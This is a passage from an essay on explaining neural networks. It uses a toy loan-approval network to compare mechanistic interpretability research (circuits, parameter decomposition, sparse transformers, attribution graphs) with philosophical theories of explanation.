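With the weights, the engineers can write out the loan network's entire function. Unit h1 is on when income (x1) exceeds debt (x2), and h2 is on when debt exceeds 2 (20,000 euros). For each of the four combinations, they drop the units that are off and simplify. With both on, the score is (x1 − x2) − 2·(x2 − 2) − 1, which equals x1 − 3·x2 + 3.

| Income above debt? | Debt above 2? | Score | Approved if | Example |
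|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | x1 − x2 − 1 | Income is at least debt + 1 | Ben |
| Yes | Yes | x1 − 3·x2 + 3 | Income is at least 3·debt − 3 | Ana |
| No | No | −1 | Never | Cal |
| No | Yes | 3 − 2·x2 | Never | Income 2, debt 3 |

These four formulas are a complete system-level explanation with perfect fidelity. The decisions alone follow one rule, which is to approve if income is at least the larger of debt + 1 and 3·debt − 3. The system therefore never approves anyone whose debts equal or exceed their income, and once debt is above 20,000 euros, each extra 1,000 euros of debt requires another 3,000 euros of income. The table also shows where each gradient stops being valid. For example, Cal's flat region ends as soon as his income exceeds his debt.

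The list grows quickly. With two inputs, a single layer of n ReLU units creates up to 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 regions, which is 4 for two units and 1,276 for fifty. With twenty inputs and fifty units, the maximum is about 114 trillion. That is too many to read, so researchers look instead for parts of a network that do the same job across many regions.

### Circuits traced by hand

Some of the first detailed results came from InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues found a group of neurons in its early layers that detects curves. The group spans five layers and about 50,000 parameters. Kästner and Crook describe how the team generated the image that most strongly activated each neuron, sorted the neurons into families and followed the weights back to the input. Simple edge filters feed into line detectors, which combine into curve detectors.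 To test this account, one of the researchers set the weights of a new curve-detecting network by hand. It responded to test images much as the original did, which would have been unlikely if the account were wrong.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out a complete algorithm from the weights of a one-layer transformer, a small example of the kind of network behind current language models. They had trained it to add two numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network converts each number into sines and cosines at a few frequencies and combines them with the trigonometric identities for sums. It then scores each candidate answer c by adding up terms proportional to

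cos(2πk·(a + b − c)/113)

for several whole numbers k. All the cosines equal 1 when c is the right answer. For a wrong answer they fall out of step and the total is lower. Nobody had programmed this method. The result became a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, but modular addition has an exact mathematical structure that ordinary text lacks.

### Decomposing the weights

Much of the work on language models examines activations instead of weights. Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) describes how Anthropic researchers split the activity of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, which respond to things like DNA sequences or legal language. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) notes that such methods do not yet break the model itself down into a small set of reusable mechanisms. If the mechanisms a model learns in training are in its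 weights, it seems natural to look for them there.

Standard matrix factorizations are one way to split a network's parameters into components. But *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that the usual one, singular value decomposition, handles only one layer at a time and cannot separate mechanisms that overlap in the same space. The paper's own method produced components that each needed as much memory as the whole network, so it was impractical for large networks.

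*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses much smaller components, splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece computes one weighted sum of the inputs and adds it to the outputs in fixed proportions. The pieces must add up to the original matrix, and as few as possible should matter for any one input. A piece does not matter for an input if removing it, wholly or partly and together with any other unneeded pieces, leaves the output unchanged.

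The first layer of the loan network splits into two such pieces. One reads income minus debt and writes to h1, and the other reads debt and writes to h2. Ben's score depends only on the first piece, so deleting the second would not change it. Ana's score depends on both pieces, Cal's depends on neither, and the score of an applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 3 depends only on the second. One could also split the same weights into an income piece and a debt piece, but Ben's score would then depend on both, so the method favors the first split.

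Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. One network represented five features in two dimensions, and the method recovered the network's five pieces almost exactly. Another computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons, and the method found one piece of the input matrix for each function.

A year later, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the first decomposition of a whole language model, a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters. The decomposition splits the model's 24 weight matrices (all except those that convert between words and vectors) into 9,972 working pieces, of which about 205 matter at any one position in a text. Many have recognizable roles. For example, two pieces in an attention layer, which moves information between words, together detect "it" followed by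 a verb such as "is".

How closely this decomposition matches the original model depends on the test. Its average prediction error is 2.72 with every piece in place, compared with 2.71 for the original model, and rises to 2.94 with only the pieces marked as important. The original had reached that level after about 12% of its training. A harsher test searches for the most damaging way to remove pieces marked as unimportant. The divergence from the original's predictions, where 0 means identical, was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160, so removing some combinations of "unimportant" pieces changes the predictions a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness would be too strict a demand, because the search can exploit random noise, but they say the decomposition is less robust than they would like.

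The method also takes a lot of computation. Training took 400,000 steps, each with several runs of the model plus an auxiliary network wider than the model itself. Part of the model's computation remains unexplained, because the team has only begun to study how the pieces interact at the model's nonlinear operations.

In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduced the computation needed by decomposing only what a model uses on chosen inputs. For CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, they used about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition and found 1,638 pieces. A model built from only those pieces stayed fairly close to the original on CSS (a divergence of about 0.6) but diverged much more on every other language they tried (2 or more).

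They also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting its word embeddings. They found 248 pieces involved in completing the lines "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", which Python programmers usually use to import two popular libraries. When they swapped the output directions within two pairs of pieces, the model completed each line with the other library's abbreviation, with almost no effect on most other text. This is good evidence that the pieces are real, because the method does not train them to survive such swaps. However, if a network has a backup mechanism for the same job, the method may find only one of the two, and deleting a fact from a model would require finding both. There were early signs of this problem in the CSS results.

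### Networks trained to be readable

Another approach is to train a network so that its weights are easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could perform it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well.

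One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer has one neuron that detects an opening quotation mark and another whose activation is positive or negative depending on whether the mark is single or double. Later, an attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The full circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Across the tasks, the model could still do the task when the team disabled everything outside the circuit, but did much worse when they disabled only the circuit.

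A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from the weights that a very long list would dilute this average, so that the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. No one had yet seen this mistake, but the model did make it, and so did dense models of similar ability.

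Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, and each hand-checked circuit took about a day of a researcher's time. The team has not been able to keep the models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They do not expect to build a frontier model this way, and suggest instead training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with links that translate between the two. They have preliminary results for two tasks.

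A sparse model can contain a readable circuit even though most of its nonzero weights have no reliable short description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set single weights to zero and had a language model write a short program describing where the predictions changed. A weight passed if its description also worked on new text. Sparsity helped, with 15% and 9.6% of the sampled nonzero weights passing in two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, roughly a quarter passed. These descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

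### Why training produced this function

The parameters show what a network computes, but a different network might have fitted the same training data. Suppose the loan network had learned only from the scores of Ana, Ben and Cal. Lowering its debt threshold from 20,000 to 15,000 euros and halving the penalty weight from −2 to −1 would leave all three scores unchanged. But an applicant with an income of 32,000 euros and a debt of 20,000 would score 0.2 on the original network and −0.3 on the altered one, so the altered network would refuse her. Three examples cannot determine nine parameters, so the choice between these networks would depend on the training procedure, including the initial parameter values.

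Many large networks are overparameterized, meaning that they have many parameters compared with the number of training examples. They often do well on new cases, although one would expect them to overfit, which means fitting the accidents of the training data and doing badly on new cases. The architecture cannot be the whole reason they do well, since Adebayo and colleagues' networks could also memorize randomly shuffled labels, where there was nothing general to learn.

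Räz calls an answer to this puzzle a theoretical explanation because it would concern a whole class of models rather than a single one. He expects it to be at least partly statistical, and perhaps to include facts about the kinds of data that networks handle well. In 2024 he found promising proposals but no satisfactory answer. He also describes a related puzzle, which is why training, which adjusts the weights in small steps that reduce the error, often finds a nearly optimal solution instead of getting stuck at a mediocre one. Mathematicians have proved that training will succeed in this way for some simplified networks, such as linear ones with a single hidden layer, but this again explains only how the success is possible.

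The modular-addition network first memorized its training examples and only much later began to answer new ones correctly. Because Nanda and colleagues knew which circuit to look for, they could see it forming gradually before the test results improved. This explains how one very small network came to generalize, but it is not a theory of why neural networks generalize.

The question also matters in practice. Räz suggests that a good theory would show when networks rely on features that merely accompany the right answer, as the husky classifier relied on snow. Developers now mostly have to find such cases one at a time.

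### Do explanations of the parts explain the whole?

Kästner and Crook think research on explainable AI has been too piecemeal. In its usual approach, which they call "divide and conquer", researchers develop many methods and match each to a particular audience and question. A bank might use LIME to check a classifier and counterfactuals to advise applicants. Kästner and Crook accept that this can work well for those purposes, but they object that the results remain unconnected, so nobody learns how the parts of the system work together or how it will behave in a new situation.

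One example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. An attribution method could highlight the label, but this would not explain why the label counted for more than the apple. Inside the network, researchers found neurons that respond to both pictures and written words, which made the mistake easy to understand and predict.

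Kästner and Crook call an explanation holistic if it captures the whole functional structure of a trained model. This is more demanding than being global. A graph of the loan network's average score against debt would be global, but it would not show that one unit measures surplus income and another measures excess debt.

Rabiza connects this kind of research to the philosophy of biology, where explaining something often means describing its mechanism: the parts, what each one does, and how they are organized to produce the result. Researchers break the task into smaller functions (decomposition), assign each function to a part (localization) and sometimes rebuild the system from what they have learned (recomposition). For the loan network, a researcher might guess that it penalizes large debts separately and that h2 does this. Switching off h2 raises Ana's score from −1.5 to −0.5 and leaves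 Ben's unchanged, as the guess implies. The work on curve detectors followed the same steps, including recomposition.

Creel doubted that a map of parts would be much use when the parts are as small and numerous as neurons. Rabiza replies that researchers can choose larger units, such as circuits or patterns of activity across many neurons. Rabiza's reply seems right for curve detectors and quotation marks, where a few sentences describe thousands of parameters or a whole circuit. It is harder to judge for abilities whose mechanisms nobody has traced.

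Philosophers might also object that a neural network is not a mechanism, because it is a mathematical description and a complete mechanistic explanation would include the physical machine. Rabiza accepts that explanations of networks are only "mechanism sketches" that leave out the hardware, but argues that they are usually enough to find out why an algorithm succeeded or failed. He also admits that a correct account of a network's parts may mean little to people without technical training.

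The more serious objection is that these explanations cover only small models or small parts of models. The curve detectors are one circuit in the early layers of an image classifier, and each of OpenAI's circuits performs one simple task. As of July 2026, the 67-million-parameter model was the largest that anyone had decomposed in full. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, about 2,600 times as many. Vigouroux and Sharkey call even the 12-layer model that they partly decomposed "tiny by frontier-model standards".

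Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to inspect every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that software can do some of the inspection. They also expect findings from one model to carry over to others. OpenAI's bracket result is some evidence for this, since the mistake also appeared in dense models. Researchers also have advantages that neuroscientists lack, including complete access to the weights and the ability to run any experiment.

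These replies assume that a fairly short description exists. But Gao and colleagues say that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. If so, better software and more computing power would produce longer explanations, but not ones that a person could use.

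## Does explaining the whole model already explain each output?

In one sense it does. Anyone who has the four formulas for the loan network can put in Ana's income of 3 and debt of 2.5 and get 3 − 7.5 + 3 = −1.5. They can also compute her gradient, the debt at which the lender would approve her and, after choosing a baseline, her Shapley values. More generally, Räz says that information about all of a model's input-output pairs entails the answer to every question about what a different input would have produced. If people could have such a global explanation, he argues, separate counterfactual explanations would be superfluous.

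This argument doesn't cover some questions about an output. As the rescaled network showed, the scores alone don't determine how a network computed them. The parameters do, but they don't explain why the lender uses this network instead of another. Räz counts that as a legitimate reading of "why was I refused?" He points out that asking for the nearest approved input takes the model for granted, when the model itself may need to be justified.

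### Hempel's model and the list of weights

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks of any size are already explainable, because a list of the parameters and the input explains the output in a sense that philosophers of science have long used.

That sense is the deductive-nomological model, which Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) set out in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*. They give four conditions. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that the deduction needs, it must be testable by observation or experiment, and it must be true. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly and then rises. It drops because the glass warms first and expands, which makes more room inside. The drop and rise follow from the laws of heat conduction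 and expansion, together with the fact that the thermometer is a glass tube partly filled with mercury. Hempel and Oppenheim add that a fully adequate explanation could also have served as a prediction if someone had known it in time.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this model of explanation to a network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density, a risk factor for cancer. In clinical use, its classifications matched those of experts 90% of the time. They would explain one classification by deducing it from a list of every weight and connection, the numbers that represent the image, and the rule that the network assigns an image to the most probable class. In Ana's case, the architecture and the nine parameters take the place of the laws, her income and debt are the conditions, and −1.5 is the conclusion.

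The list for the mammogram network is far longer, but Erasmus and colleagues argue that length makes no difference. If a conclusion follows from one law, it also follows from any set of more detailed laws that jointly entail that law. Their indefeasibility thesis says that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable. Complexity does reduce understanding, which depends on the person, so they treat methods such as LIME as ways to turn an explanation that people cannot follow into one that they can. One way to do this is to restrict the explanation to fewer cases. For example, a network that computes the absolute value of a number follows the simpler rule "output equals input" when the number is positive. Ana's formula, x1 − 3·x2 + 3, is a restriction of the same kind.

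Deducing a fact is not always enough to explain it, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard counterexample of a flagpole. One can deduce the length of its shadow from its height and the angle of the sun. One can also deduce its height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the flagpole is that tall. Similarly, given the loan network's weights, an income of 3 and a score of −1.5, one can deduce that Ana's debt is 2.5, but her score is not the reason she is in debt.

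A list of weights can also contain irrelevant items. Ben's list would include the penalty weight of −2, even though his h2 is 0 and changing that weight would not change his score. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought irrelevancies "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations". Erasmus and colleagues accept that irrelevancies make an explanation worse, but not that they disqualify it as an explanation.

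### Páez's three objections

Páez considers the indefeasibility thesis either trivial or false. It is trivial if "explanation" means whatever produced the output, known or unknown, but he argues that it is false if the thesis means that someone can always write down a true account of what produced the output.

Páez's first objection is that weights are particular facts, not laws. Hempel required laws to be general, whereas "the bias of h2 is −2" describes one part of one network. Páez is right about the list of weights, but the formula it determines is general, because it gives a score for every possible applicant, including people who will never apply.

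Hempel and Oppenheim's discussion gives some support for treating the loan formula as a law. They deny that "every apple in this basket is red" is a law, since it covers only a few objects and does not follow from any wider law. But they allow "derivative" laws, which may name a particular object if they follow from more fundamental laws. A true general statement about how bodies fall on the moon is an example. The loan formula names a particular network and follows from its parameters by arithmetic. Arithmetic is not a law of nature, so the match is imperfect, but the formula still seems closer to the law about the moon than to the statement about the apples.

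Losing this point might not matter much. Biologists and economists explain things with generalizations that have exceptions or a narrow scope, and some philosophers conclude that explanations do not need laws. Replying to another critic in *Interpretability and Unification*, Erasmus and Brunet (2022) concede that a description of a network may explain only that network's outputs. They say that this makes the explanation less unifying, but that it is still an explanation.

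Páez's second objection is that nobody can make sense of the relation between the input features and the learned parameters. In a nonlinear network, the effect of one input depends on the others, so he doubts that any single lawlike statement could express that relation. The loan network is a counterexample to the general claim, because four short formulas describe it exactly even though the effect of debt on its score varies with income. Large networks are hard to understand because of their size, and perhaps because they lack any simple pattern, rather than because they are nonlinear. Erasmus and colleagues can accept this objection, since it concerns whether people understand the deduction, not whether the output follows.

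The third objection is that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using. Páez relies on a textbook definition by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, in which a model is identifiable if a large enough training set could rule out all but one setting of its parameters. Neural networks usually aren't identifiable. If an engineer swaps h1 and h2 along with their weights, every score stays the same, so nobody could use any collection of loan records to tell the two settings apart. Páez concludes that the true description of the model exists but is "forever inaccessible to human subjects".

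That does not follow for someone who holds the weights. The definition concerns what one can infer from data, but the lender's engineers don't need to infer the parameters because they can read them from a file. Researchers traced curve detectors and quotation-mark circuits by examining hidden layers in the same way.

The objection does affect Ana, and an auditor with black-box access, since neither can check that the lender's list is the one that produced her score. This matters little if the possible networks are exactly equivalent, like the swapped version, because they all give the same outputs for other inputs. It matters more if the networks only fit the same data equally well. The version with a debt threshold of 15,000 euros matched all three training scores, but it would refuse an applicant whom the original approves.

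### Does an explanation have to be understood?

Räz does not count a complete list of everything behind an output as an explanation. In his view, an explanation must be based on fact, and people must be able to grasp it, at least with training or guidance. The two requirements conflict because simplifying an account to make it easier to grasp usually makes it less accurate. *Understanding Idealization and Explainable AI* likewise counts a system as explainable when an accompanying explanation enables the people concerned to understand why the system made a decision.

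Erasmus and colleagues object that understanding varies from person to person. An account that makes sense to a network's engineer may mean nothing to the radiologist who uses it, and they do not want the same text to count as an explanation for one but not the other. Räz's partial answer is that the standard for scientific explanations is what a scientific community can grasp, not what any one individual can.

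Much of this dispute is about the word "explanation". Both sides can agree that the list is true, that the output follows from it and that hardly anyone would learn much by reading it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On that view, the loan network's parameters contain the explanation of Ana's refusal, and writing out the four formulas extracts it.

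### What would have happened otherwise?

The philosopher James Woodward proposed a requirement that depends neither on laws nor on anyone's psychology. Buijsman quotes his 2003 definition and applies it to AI. To explain why a variable Y has the value y, one needs a generalization G that relates changes in another variable, X, to changes in Y, and a statement that X has the value x. Both must be at least approximately true, and G must give y when X is x. There must also be some way of changing X to another value, x′, for which G correctly gives a different result, y′. For an algorithm b with actual input X₁, another input X₂ and a permitted error ε, Buijsman writes this as

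G(X₁) = b(X₁) ± ε, G(X₂) = b(X₂) ± ε, b(X₁) ≠ b(X₂)

When Ana deduces her output from her formula, she also explains it. The formula gives −1.5 for her actual debt and correctly gives −0.3 for a debt of 21,000 euros. Cal may be able to deduce his output without being able to explain it, depending on what the lender tells him.

| What Cal learns, besides his own figures | Does his score of −1 follow? | Does it cover a different score? |
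|---|---|---|
| The score is −1 whenever debt is at most 2 and income is no higher than debt | Yes | No |
| With an income of 2.5, he would have scored 0 | No | Yes, but only one case |
| For debts up to 2, the score is −1 plus any amount by which income exceeds debt | Yes | Yes |
| The architecture and all nine parameters | Yes | Yes, after some arithmetic |

The first statement is true, short and sufficient to deduce Cal's score, but it does not meet Woodward's requirement because everyone it covers scores −1. The second is a counterfactual without a generalization. Buijsman cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) that supports his doubts about such explanations. Participants saw a system's advice on insulin doses. Those who also saw two counterfactual cases for each piece of advice were no better than those who saw no explanation at identifying the decisive factor or predicting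 the system's behavior. Those who saw a rule were better at identifying the factor but not at predicting the behavior. The researchers suspected that their rules, which each covered a single decision, were too narrow.

The full list of parameters meets both Woodward's requirement and the demand for deduction, since anyone who has it can run the network on other inputs. Buijsman accepts that even a table linking every possible input to its output would count as a generalization, but he thinks it would be a poor explanation, based on his account of explanatory depth.

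### What changes with a billion parameters?

The deduction still works for a network with a billion parameters. If the network uses each parameter once, one output takes about two billion multiplications and additions. A person doing one per second without a break would need about 63 years to check the result. A computer needs a fraction of a second, and a person can use it to answer any particular what-if question just as quickly by running the network again.

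Questions that range over many inputs, such as what is the smallest change that would get an application approved, are harder to answer. The parameters determine the answer, but finding it may mean searching trillions of regions, even in a small network. Räz therefore concedes that output-level explanations are not superfluous when a function is too complex to grasp, because people then have to rely on approximations and particular counterfactuals.

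Approximations can go wrong in ways that the output itself does not reveal. With the wider sampling described earlier, LIME's formula for Ana is

score ≈ −1.5 + 0.625·(x1 − 3) − 1.875·(x2 − 2.5)

This gives her actual score exactly. But if she reduced her debt to 20,000 euros, it would give her a score of about −0.56, while the network would give her 0 and approve the loan.

Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, doubts that explanations at one level can replace those at another. Nobody needs to explain a computer program by the movement of electrons in the processor, although that movement carries the program out. Each level has its own stable generalizations, which a more detailed account may obscure. This is compatible with the entailment argument, because Yao accepts that the levels can depend on one another. In the loan network, a researcher can derive a rule from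 the weights with a little algebra: while income exceeds debt, each euro of debt above 20,000 lowers the score three times as much as a euro below it. In a large network, the researcher would first have to work out which generalizations to look for.

### What if the output is sampled?

In a language model, the network usually computes a probability for each possible next word, and separate software then picks one at random. The parameters and the input therefore determine the probabilities but not the word.

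Suppose the lender used its network in this way and approved each applicant with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Ana's chance would be about 18%. If the lender then approved her, the parameters would entail that decision only together with the random number the software drew, which is a fact about one run and not about the model.

Philosophers disagree about what the probabilities alone explain. Hempel held that a statistical explanation must make the outcome highly probable, so the network could explain Ana's refusal, which had a probability of 82%, but not her approval. Salmon thought that the same facts explain a likely and an unlikely outcome equally well. A third view is that these facts explain only the probabilities. This view seems to fit a sampled output best, since nothing in the network distinguishes the occasions when Ana is approved from those when she is refused.

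We can still answer Woodward's kind of question here, because a cause can change the probability of an outcome instead of the outcome itself. If Ana reduced her debt to 20,000 euros, her chance of approval would rise from 18% to 50%.

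## Can explanations of many outputs be combined into an explanation of the model?

Suppose the lender never releases its network but explains every decision. After a few years, a consumer group might have thousands of these explanations and want to know how the lender treats debt in general. Explanations of every possible output would answer the question, but the group has only a sample. It has to infer the rest, and how well it does so depends partly on how it combines the explanations.

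### Picking cases, adding up shares and merging rules

The group could start by reading a few well-chosen explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues published a method for choosing them, SP-LIME, alongside LIME. It explains many outputs and gives each input feature j an importance

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|)

where wᵢⱼ is the weight of feature j in the explanation of output i. It then picks a fixed number of cases, one at a time, so that the features with a nonzero weight in at least one of them have the largest possible total importance. With a text classifier, this keeps a reader from seeing the same few words over and over.

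SP-LIME selects examples whose explanations together cover as many features as possible, but it doesn't account for how a feature's effect changes between examples. The loan network has only two features, and Ben's explanation gives weight to both. Once SP-LIME has picked Ben, no other applicant increases that coverage, so a reader might never see Ana, whose weight on debt is three times his.

TreeExplainer, a later method by Lundberg and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for models made of decision trees, quickly enough to explain every case in a dataset. Analysts often rank the features by averaging each one's absolute Shapley values across cases. We can do the same for the loan network, with (2, 1) as the baseline.

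| Applicant | Debt | Share for income | Share for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2.5 | 0.75 | −2.25 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cal | 1.5 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| Average of absolute values | | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Income and debt tie in the ranking, although debt counts three times as much as income for Ana and not at all for Ben. A plot of the individual shares keeps more of the information. For applicants with an income of 30,000 euros, debt's share is 1 − x2 up to a debt of 20,000 euros and 4 − 2.5·x2 from there to 30,000, where x2 is debt in tens of thousands of euros. The plot therefore bends at 20,000 euros. Above that, its slope is −2.5, while the network's slope for these applicants is −3. The plot is less steep because half of the Shapley calculation uses the baseline applicant's lower income. From this plot, the consumer group would find the threshold but underestimate the penalty for debt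 above it.

GLocalX, which Setzu and colleagues published in 2021, starts from rules that each explain one output and merges similar ones step by step. A true rule for Ana is "refuse if income is at most 3 and debt is above 2", and one for Cal is "refuse if income is below 2 and debt is at least 1". The narrowest rule of this form that covers both is "refuse if income is at most 3 and debt is at least 1", but it would wrongly refuse Ben. GLocalX therefore checks each merger against data and weighs the loss of accuracy against the gain in brevity. This check can catch the error about Ben only if the data include people like him.

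### What an average hides

Among applicants whose income exceeds their debt, the gradient for debt is −1 for debts up to 20,000 euros and −3 for larger debts. If half of these applicants are in each group, the average gradient is −2, which is not the gradient for any applicant. If nine in ten have the smaller debts, the average is −1.2, although the network is the same. An analyst who sorted the gradients by debt before averaging would get −1 and −3 and see the change at 20,000 euros.

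Researchers who look for circuits in language models run the same risk. They usually score every connection in the network on many examples of a task, average the scores and keep the top-ranked connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested this method on examples that the model may not all process the same way. They mixed two tasks, adding numbers and recalling which object is in which box, and extracted one circuit from an 8-billion-parameter model. They measured its faithfulness, where 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's behavior and 0 means it does no better than an empty circuit.

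The mixed circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. However, the addition-only circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the boxes-only circuit scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit can therefore pass the usual test while combining two largely unrelated mechanisms.

This can also happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the sentence structure, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. They therefore group examples with similar attributions before averaging, much like sorting applicants by debt, and treat the groups as hypotheses about the model's mechanisms. Franco and Rohr (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied a task in which a sentence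 names two people and says that one of them gave something away, and the model has to name the recipient. They also found that the circuits for single prompts form distinct clusters.

How well circuits combine also depends on the size of their parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, across six tasks and five models. When they built circuits from large components, such as attention heads, a median of 88.6% of a circuit's components recurred in at least half of the examples. For circuits built from single neurons, the figure was 3.9%. But the large components were hardly specific to any task. With one of their two scoring methods, disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's. The neuron circuits were more specific to their tasks, but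 they had few recurring neurons that could be combined.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces the steps by which a language model produced one output. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built these graphs for a small 18-layer model and for Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a replacement for part of each model, made of up to 30 million internal features. Unlike input features such as income, these are patterns of activity that often respond to something recognizable, such as the word "digital".

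The replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the two match exactly. They also hold fixed the model's attention patterns, which determine how it moves information between words. Each internal feature's input is then a simple sum, in which an earlier feature s contributes

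(activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

to a later feature t. The graph shows these contributions as arrows. Since there can be millions of them, software prunes the graph, typically removing about nine in ten features while losing about 20% of the behavior explained.

For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku has parallel paths. One uses the final 6 and 9 to determine that the sum ends in 5, while others estimate its size, and together they give 95. The team tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The model then answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. When the team suppressed the features for the final 9, the answer was 91, but by the same reasoning it should have been 92, so the graph is only roughly right. Like Ana's gradient, it describes the model's behavior near one input.

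### Connections that hold for every prompt

Some of the weights between internal features are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate such a "virtual weight" by comparing what feature s writes into the model's shared workspace with what feature t reads from it:

V(s, t) = (total written by s in the layers before t) · (what t reads)

The dot denotes an inner product, which is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. A reader might hope to read a table of these weights in the same way as the loan network's nine parameters.

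The difficulty is interference. A model represents far more features than its workspace has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. For example, three unit-length directions spread evenly over a plane are 120 degrees apart, so each pair has an inner product of −0.5 even if the features are unrelated. With millions of features, two that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them. Many of the strongest connections of one feature, for naming games, had no clear relation to games.

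They then adjusted each weight by how often the two features are active together. If a(s) and a(t) are the activations and E is an average over many texts, the adjusted weight is

V(s, t) × E[a(s)·a(t)] / E[a(t)]

The adjustment sets the weight between features that never occur together to 0, and many more of the remaining connections made sense. But it also removes some real connections. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two never occur together, so the adjusted weight between them is 0.

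The approach worked best on addition. The team ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most connections in the resulting map made sense as arithmetic, and the map extended the graph for 36+59 to other sums. Outside such narrow domains, the team found connections between features "rather difficult to understand". One likely reason is interference, and another is that virtual weights leave out influence that passes through attention.

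### Work on the problem since 2025

In the months after *Circuit Tracing*, Anthropic researchers worked on both difficulties. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs, though the graphs still cover one prompt at a time. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, suggested that interference may be the main obstacle to analyzing a whole model. They trained pairs of toy networks from different random starting points. The useful weights were consistently positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

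Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found interference in a trained language model with one layer and 2.9 million parameters. The model's strongest direct connection from the word fragment "IN" made "utions" more likely to come next, although "utions" never followed "IN" in the training text. The model had about 331 million virtual weights. Removing the least effective 70% of them raised its prediction error by only about 0.01, compared with an error of about 3.3 at the end of training.

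That still left roughly 100 million virtual weights, over 30 times the model's parameter count. In a random sample, nearly half of the virtual weights helped the model's predictions on average, so better filtering would probably not shorten the list enough. Turner and colleagues call identifying interference "necessary but not sufficient for reading global circuits" and suspect that researchers need to choose better features.

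Even imperfect global connections can help explain single outputs. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner describe two features that both seem to stand for "green". The adjusted weights connect one mainly to numerical color codes and the other to color names, and only suppressing the second changes the model's answer about the color of grass. In a small test, the researchers then asked Claude Opus 4.7 to pick out the influential feature in ten groups of similar-looking ones. When they also gave it the features' connections, its average score improved modestly, from 0.457 to 0.381, on a scale where 0 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5.

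Other researchers have made it easier to compare graphs. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a language model to sort features into meaningful groups, which people had previously done by hand. On two-step questions about capitals, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 prompts. The team also annotated 1,000 graphs automatically and had a language model flag the interesting ones for people to review. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) pools features across different phrasings of one fact and discards any whose effect changes direction between phrasings. This reduces noise but could discard real effects. Applied to the Shapley values above, the rule would drop income, which counted in favor of Ana and Ben and against Cal. None of this work combines graphs into an account of a whole language model.

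### Wrong generalizations

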